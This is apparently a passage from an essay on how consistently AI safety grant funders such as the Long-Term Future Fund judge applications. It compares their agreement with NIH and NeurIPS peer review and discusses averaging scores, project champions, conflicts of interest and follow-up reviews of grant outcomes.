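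But specialists can interpret a broad label differently. One might rate "hardware security" with a cheap, practical project in mind, while another thinks of redesigning computer chips. Some areas also received many more responses than others, and a few unusual opinions can make an area with few responses look controversial. The survey is a good guide to where funders might expect disagreement, but it doesn't show how often specialists would disagree about a particular application.

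Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* also separates importance from practical considerations, with one list of the 10 most important areas and another of the 10 most cost-effective. The most cost-effective work tends to be basic, such as shared tools and incident response plans. The most important work tends to need governments or large institutions, and much of it is among the hardest to carry out. Two funders using the same ratings could therefore choose different projects if they followed different lists.

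### Grant reviewers at the National Institutes of Health

Low agreement is common in the rest of science too. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 cancer research proposals, following the procedure of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications:

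intraclass correlation = variance between applications ÷ (variance between applications + variance between reviewers of the same application)

If differences between applications account for 1 unit of variance and differences between reviewers account for 3, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging several independent scores is more reliable, and the correlation between averages of four scores would rise to (4 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25), or about 0.57.

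In the NIH study, the correlation between reviewers' scores for the same application was about zero, meaning those scores were no more alike than scores for different applications. The reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a number, so even those who found similar faults could give very different scores.

However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some after revision. Suppose that, across all submissions, differences between applications and differences between reviewers each account for 4 units of variance in scores, so two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the funded applications are so similar that they account for only 0.5 units, the correlation falls to 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.11, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

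In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) used real reviews from the NIH and another organisation to show that estimates of inter-rater reliability are likely to be close to zero when a study includes only the best proposals. Across the full range of proposals, their estimates were above 0.6. Reviewers may therefore be fairly good at separating strong applications from weak ones but very poor at choosing among the strong ones, where most of the difficult funding decisions are.

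### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested its decisions by sending some papers to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 26% of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported 23% disagreement when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Both times, about half the list of accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run the process again.

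Overall disagreement was low despite the high turnover because the committees rejected most papers. If each committee accepted about 23% of papers at random, the two would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). Agreement corrected for chance is therefore 1 − 0.26 ÷ 0.35, or roughly 0.26, for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. Whole committees made these decisions after several people had read each paper, so individual reviewers would probably have agreed less.

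Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, returned to it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to the reviewers' subjective opinions. They found that higher scores predicted more citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, and concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones.

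Research proposals may be harder to judge than finished papers. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), researchers who work on language models reviewed short project ideas. The study used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other reviewers agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 66% for papers at NeurIPS 2021.

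### Whether AI safety funders look less consistent

These studies report agreement on different scales, but the figures can be roughly converted. If two judges' scores have a correlation of r and follow a bell-shaped distribution, the judges will put a random pair of items in the same order with probability 0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.5, about what Cortes and Lawrence found, corresponds to 67% agreement. The 53% agreement in the safety researchers' initial judgements corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

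That agreement looks much worse than at NeurIPS and a little better than in the NIH study. But the safety researchers, like the NIH reviewers, were choosing among items that had already been screened. Claude had written 80 proposals for each question, and the researchers saw only three, chosen partly for quality. The proposals were also short, and Si and colleagues found similarly low agreement on short proposals in another field. The benchmark's 77% has the opposite bias, because it includes only pairs that someone thought were far apart.

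These comparisons give no good reason to believe that AI safety researchers are less consistent than other scientists who judge proposals. They also don't show that the two groups are equally consistent, because nobody has had both groups judge similar material in the same amount of time.

It's harder still to draw conclusions about fund managers. Their opinions might be closer together because they can interview applicants and check references, and because many of them know the same people and read the same arguments. But they also have to judge the applicant, the need for money and the risk of harm, so they have more to disagree about. Judges in Sempere's grants experiment considered most of these questions, but he used only six judges and picked them himself.

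A fund could measure how much its managers disagree by giving some of its applications to two groups of managers who don't confer, as NeurIPS did with paper submissions. It would need to include weak applications as well as strong ones, and ask managers to score relevance separately. The LTFF's first scores of April 2019 came fairly close to this design, though each manager gave only one score per application.

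## Whether funders should try to disagree less

In June 2021, in the comments on a report by the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021), a donor asked a fund manager why grantmakers disagree so much. The EA Infrastructure Fund is a sister fund of the LTFF that supports the effective altruism movement itself.

### A donor's question and a manager's answer

The donor, who posts as weeatquince, had begun with a small complaint that two of the fund's grants seemed to belong in the LTFF. One was $88,557 for Jakob Lohmar to write a philosophy thesis at Oxford about the moral importance of the long-term future. The other was $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works with policymakers on extreme risks. The donor suggested that the managers could quickly check such grants with the LTFF and pay for them with the LTFF's money.

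Max Daniel, one of the managers, doubted that the check would be quick. He said large disagreements were "not uncommon" within his own committee, and he saw no reason to expect smaller ones between the two funds. He thought they would affect the decision on only a minority of grants, but still too many for him to assume the other fund would agree. He guessed that a grant passed to him by the LTFF would take him ten minutes about half the time and at least another hour the other half. That averages at least 35 minutes per grant for him alone.

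weeatquince found this more interesting than the paperwork and offered three possible explanations. One fund might be making poor decisions, the managers might need better ways to combine their opinions, or there might be useful lessons in the particular points on which they differed.

Daniel replied that all the funds generally made good decisions, and that some variation was unavoidable because the decisions were hard. He compared making grants to hiring, funding science and predicting which startups will succeed. With grants meant to affect the distant future, evaluators may not know whether a project will do good or harm. He agreed that better methods and a closer look at disagreements could both help, but they would take time, and the managers had very little.

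Daniel leaned towards less discussion and less combining of opinions. Some LTFF managers and Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, had told him that talking through disagreements was really helpful. Daniel couldn't explain why his experience was different and wondered whether he was just bad at learning from discussions. weeatquince suggested that other people might learn more from Daniel than he learned from them. If so, the benefit would appear in his colleagues' scores, and he would tend to underestimate it.

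Another commenter, Larks, asked whether the differences between the funds were "basically noise". Larks argued that if they were, managers at one fund could spend the other's money without asking, but if the LTFF's managers were better at judging long-term projects, they should receive those applications before anyone else did detailed work on them. Larks is right that if the differences are random, it matters little which fund decides. But averaging the two funds' judgements would still be more accurate than relying on either alone, so a second opinion could be worth having even if neither fund is better.

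The EA Infrastructure Fund's report also includes a disagreement of the kind weeatquince wanted to study. The committee split over part of a $248,300 grant to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs surveys about effective altruism. Some members thought it might be better if the organisations that would use the surveys commissioned them, since they would then be more likely to act on the results. The committee approved the application as it stood, partly because small local groups could use the research but couldn't afford to commission it. A member who preferred the other arrangement could have given the application a low score and still thought the research was important.

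### What averaging can fix

When equally informed judges give the same project very different scores, its chance of funding depends on who reads the application. Suppose a project deserves a 4 on the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5, the funding threshold is 2.5, and each judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. A judge deciding alone would reject the project about 23% of the time. Two judges deciding separately, with unrelated errors, would reach different decisions 35% of the time.

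Averaging helps because some of the errors cancel out. The variance of the average's error is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

where n is the number of judges, s² is the variance of one judge's error, and r is the correlation between the judges' errors. If r is 0, their mistakes are unrelated. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake. With five judges, the variance is 0.2s² if r is 0 and 0.6s² if r is 0.5.

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5, averaging even a thousand judges leaves a variance above 0.5s², where s² is the variance of one judge's error. Two judges with unrelated errors would bring it down to 0.5s².

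A fund can become more consistent while its decisions get worse. If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the difference between two judges' scores has variance 2s²(1 − r). If r rises from 0 to 0.5 and s² stays the same, this variance halves, so the judges appear to agree much more, but the error variance of a five-judge average triples, from 0.2s² to 0.6s².

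Discussion can increase r because judges adopt one another's mistakes, but it can also make each judge more accurate. In this example, it would have to cut each judge's error variance by two thirds to offset the higher correlation. That seems possible when someone has misread an application or missed an important paper, which were common causes of disagreement in Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals. It seems less likely when judges disagree about whether governments can regulate AI well, since an hour's conversation probably won't provide much new evidence.

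A fund can get some of both benefits if managers record their scores before they talk. It can also save time by seeking second opinions mainly on close decisions. If the threshold is 2.5 and the first manager gives a project a 5, a second manager would have to score it below 0 to bring the average under the threshold. If the first manager gives it a 3, any second score below 2 would be enough.

### Why managers may make the same mistakes

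Nobody has measured r for an AI safety fund, because that would require knowing what each project deserved. But there are good reasons to think it is well above 0.

The way funds choose their managers may reduce disagreement. When Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal joined the LTFF, the chair appointed them after consulting existing managers and advisers, according to the Long-Term Future Fund (2020). Both had worked a trial round first. This is a sensible way to find competent people, but it favours candidates whose judgement the current managers already trust, and people often trust judgement that resembles their own.

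Managers also share sources. If three of them hear about an applicant from the same researcher and the researcher is wrong, all three scores will probably be wrong in the same direction. This can happen across funds too. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) examines a grant by Longview, which advises large donors. Another funder had referred the project, and Longview asked a previous funder to explain the case for it. But Longview also consulted two independent advisers, which should have made it less likely to repeat the other funders' mistakes.

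Deference can have an even larger effect. *Request for Feedback*, a manager's proposed conflict-of-interest policy for the LTFF, states that only one person investigated most grants while the others provided basic oversight. If the others mostly trust the investigator, their votes add little. With r at 0.9, the average of five scores has an error variance of 0.92s², only 8% lower than a single score's.

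An outsider can make the managers' average estimate more accurate even if they know less about the field. Suppose two managers each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The error variance of their average is 0.75. If the fund replaces one of them with an outsider whose error variance is 1.5 but whose errors are uncorrelated with the remaining manager's, the error variance of the average falls to (1 + 1.5) ÷ 4, or about 0.63.

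Later in 2021, the EA Infrastructure Fund's managers sought a second opinion by asking Vollmer for a quick spot check of their grants. He thought very few might fall below the bar, according to *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021). This was somewhat reassuring, but Vollmer worked closely with the managers and may have shared many of their views.

### The case for champions

Averaging scores can work against a project that one manager loves. On the LTFF's scale, one score of 5 and four scores of 0 average to 1, well below every threshold the fund is known to have used between 2022 and 2023. Habryka made a similar complaint about consensus in 2019.

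Part of the problem is that the scale stops at 5, so a manager who thinks a project is 20 times as valuable as an ordinary good grant can't express this. If the managers estimated value directly, a project with one estimate of 100 and four of 0 would average 20, while a project that all five valued at 5 would average 5. The fund would then choose the project with one champion, even though it was still taking an average.

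Removing the limit, however, could let one overexcited judge outweigh everyone else. In Sempere's study of research works, some judges spread their values far more widely than others. If a fund averaged such values without adjusting for how each judge uses numbers, the judge with the widest spread would make most of the decisions.

The best argument for champions is that a specialist may notice something most judges miss. This matters a lot if a fund expects most of its grants to fail and a few to have very large benefits. An unusual project may have no close precedent, so judges who compare projects with past successes could easily underrate it.

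How often would a champion need to be right? Suppose the champion gives a strange project a 10% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 10. The other managers put the chance at 1%, for an expected value of 1. The same money could pay for a safe project worth 5. If q is the probability that the champion is right, the strange project is worth

10q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 9q

This is more than 5 only if q is above 4/9, or about 44%. If success would produce 400 units instead of 100, the champion needs to be right only about 3% of the time. The case for the champion therefore depends heavily on the size of the possible benefit. Anyone can claim an enormous benefit for work on catastrophic risk, and such claims are very hard to disprove.

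A fund that lets any one enthusiastic judge approve a grant will also tend to choose projects that that judge has overrated. The table continues the earlier example, with a threshold of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2 points for each judge's errors. It shows the chance of funding for a project that deserves a 4 and for one that deserves a 1.

| How the fund decides | Project that deserves 4 | Project that deserves 1 |
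|---|---|---|
| One judge | 77% | 23% |
| Average of five judges, r = 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Average of five judges, r = 0.5 | 83% | 17% |
| Any one of five judges can approve it, r = 0 | Over 99% | 72% |

If any judge can approve a grant, the fund almost never misses the good project, but it also funds the weak one 72% of the time. The judges in this example are equally well informed, so a project's champion is just the judge who overestimates it most. Defenders of this role would say that real champions often know something their colleagues don't. Each explanation may fit some grants, and a fund can't tell which applies from a high score alone.

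Champions are less risky when their budget is limited, because they have to choose among the projects they like. The LTFF's discretionary lists of 2019 worked this way, as does the S-Process. It seems reasonable for most funds to allocate the bulk of their money using several independent scores and leave the rest to individual managers. The share left to managers should depend on how often champions turn out to be right.

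### When the champion is a friend

The person who knows most about an unusual project is often a friend or colleague of the applicant. The manager who drafted the LTFF's conflict-of-interest policy gave this as a reason to let friends and colleagues of applicants vote.

The draft added to CEA's existing rules on financial and professional ties. A close family relationship was enough reason for a manager to withdraw from a decision, as was a current romantic relationship or one that had ended within the past year. Housemates and close friends could still vote, but the fund would have to disclose the connection if it made the grant. The same applied to people who had worked together on a significant project, which the draft defined as one with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work. Ordinary friends didn't have to disclose anything.

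Several commenters thought this was too lenient. One wanted managers to withdraw if they were close friends with the applicant or actively working with them. Another thought withdrawal had few downsides, since the manager could still provide information while the others voted, and the others would have to investigate the grant more carefully. A third said managers who withdrew shouldn't argue for the grant either, and that the rest of the team should do its own research to avoid favouring people inside the community.

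The drafter replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it, and that the whole team couldn't realistically spend more than an hour on each grant. If the best-informed manager withdrew, the others would either miss some of the most valuable grants or, as the drafter warned in *Request for Feedback*, vote mostly on trust in that manager.

This is difficult for a small, part-time team, but it also weakens the case for champions. If nobody else at the fund can evaluate a project, nobody can tell whether its champion has special knowledge or just likes the applicant. Letting the champion vote doesn't solve that problem. At the time, the LTFF looked for more references and other outside evidence when the only strong supporters had a possible conflict of interest. This can work well if the references come from people outside the same social circle.

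The LTFF's reports show that managers championed people they were close to. Alex Zhu's 2019 grants to a former co-founder, a friend and a housemate totaled $73,000. The fund's disclosures of these ties don't show whether the grants were bad or whether Zhu would have supported equally good work by strangers. He may have known these people's abilities better than anyone else on the team did.

Outsiders can't count how often conflicts of interest affected decisions. Under the draft policy, the fund would generally keep managers' withdrawals private. A good project could therefore lose its best-informed supporter without anyone outside the fund knowing.

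The EA Infrastructure Fund's rule is stricter in one respect. Managers closely associated with a potential grantee may not advocate for it, according to EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*. In one of the fund's cases, a conflict became clear only after the decision. Daniel, who worked at Oxford, retroactively withdrew from the decision on Lohmar's thesis after the plan for managing his conflicts there changed. His withdrawal corrected the record but couldn't undo any influence he had already had on his colleagues.

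A reasonable compromise would be to let a manager who favors a project but has a conflict of interest explain it, while requiring support from another manager who has no connection to the applicant. The second manager wouldn't need to be as excited about the project, but would need to have checked its main claims independently. Some good projects would go unfunded because nobody had time to check them, though a fund with more staff would lose fewer.

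### How the grants turned out

The public data can't show whether contested grants did worse than others. The best attempt to follow up on LTFF grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which reports what happened to grants from November 2018 and April 2019. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
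| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with very little information had also succeeded, the share of successful grants would have been 74%. Sempere described the success rate as 30% to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

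The verdicts are rough. Sempere worked mostly from brief internet searches and consulted few other people. When he followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because he had possible conflicts of interest.

Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This suggests that a manager can learn a lot from an applicant's record, perhaps more than from another discussion with colleagues. But these grantees may be easier to find online, which would make them look more successful in a study like this.

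Habryka's three dissents fall outside the sample because they concern a later round, which the Long-Term Future Fund paid out on 31 August 2019. The April round did include grants he had serious reservations about, such as those to Alex Turner and AI Safety Camp, but Sempere kept nearly all his verdicts on individual grants private. He worried that a negative public review could hurt people who had taken a worthwhile risk, and that some of his judgements might be wrong. He shared the full version with some of the LTFF's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

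Sempere published two examples, one of which was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he didn't know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

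The other was the $50,000 grant to Kocherga, the Moscow café that the EA Meta Fund had declined to support. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the café open until 2020, after which it became financially independent. By 2021 it was running eight to 12 online events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. This is the closest thing to a published outcome for a contested grant, but the evidence comes mostly from the organiser, and the LTFF's report doesn't give the Meta Fund's reasons for declining.

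Even with all the verdicts, the sample would probably be too small to show whether disagreement is related to success. Suppose five of the 17 grants with clear outcomes had been contested, and two of those succeeded, compared with nine of the other 12. The success rates would be 40% and 75%. But if disagreement had nothing to do with success, contested grants would still trail by at least this much about 21% of the time by chance.

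### Later reviews and a better test

A post called *Review of past grants* drew attention to a failure in 2022. EA Funds had given $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the post reported no mention of the game online. The main evaluator replied that he probably wouldn't make the grant again, partly because it had produced no high-quality work and partly because money had become scarcer.

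This case doesn't help compare contested grants with others, because the public doesn't know whether any manager opposed the grant. The author also chose the case because it was surprising, so it can't show how often the fund's grants failed.

The comments on *Review of past grants* show that people can disagree about results as well as prospects. One commenter was sceptical of educational games and pointed to Universal Paperclips, a game about a dangerous AI system. More than 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days, but the commenter knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it. Another commenter knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game and thought it had very likely been worth more than $100,000. A follow-up study would therefore need several judges too.

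Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) covered the LTFF, but mainly examined how it made decisions. Giving What We Can recommended the fund and said it should improve the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning it recorded for grants. The evaluations took an average of about 10 researcher-days per organisation, including planning. In his report on Longview, Townsend wrote that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant is good or harmful, and that the field has no widely accepted measures of success. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, probably in early 2027.

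Longview sometimes writes down predictions when it makes a grant. Townsend checked one set against public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. But Longview told him that it now checks its predictions only when it renews a grant. Projects that go badly are less likely to seek or win renewal, so the predictions it checks may make its judgement look better than it is.

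The EA Infrastructure Fund granted $50,000 to Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, although Ben Kuhn, a guest manager, had serious doubts about its research. Kuhn publicly gave Giving Green about a 30% chance of producing a convincing update on grassroots activism, and the fund made further money conditional on such an update. The fund planned to ask outside climate researchers to judge the work, although Vollmer guessed that it would consult only one to three.

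Predictions like these could help a fund find out whether its champions deserve more influence. If a champion gives 20 projects a 60% chance of success each and the sceptics give them 10%, the champion expects 12 successes and the sceptics expect two. Even a result between the two would be informative.

The LTFF could have used its past grants to test whether contested grants succeed at a different rate from others. It made hundreds of grants, its managers scored them, and grantees had to send progress reports every six months. It would need roughly 100 contested grants and 100 others to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%. Reviewers should rate the outcomes without knowing how the managers scored the grants.

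One commenter on the video game post proposed spending 2% of grant money on an outside evaluation. A fund that gives away $1 million a year would then have $60,000 to review three years of grants, which the commenter thought would pay a competent person for four to six months. The evaluator would also need to follow some rejected applicants who had a champion, because the unusual projects that averaging had kept out would not be among the funded ones.
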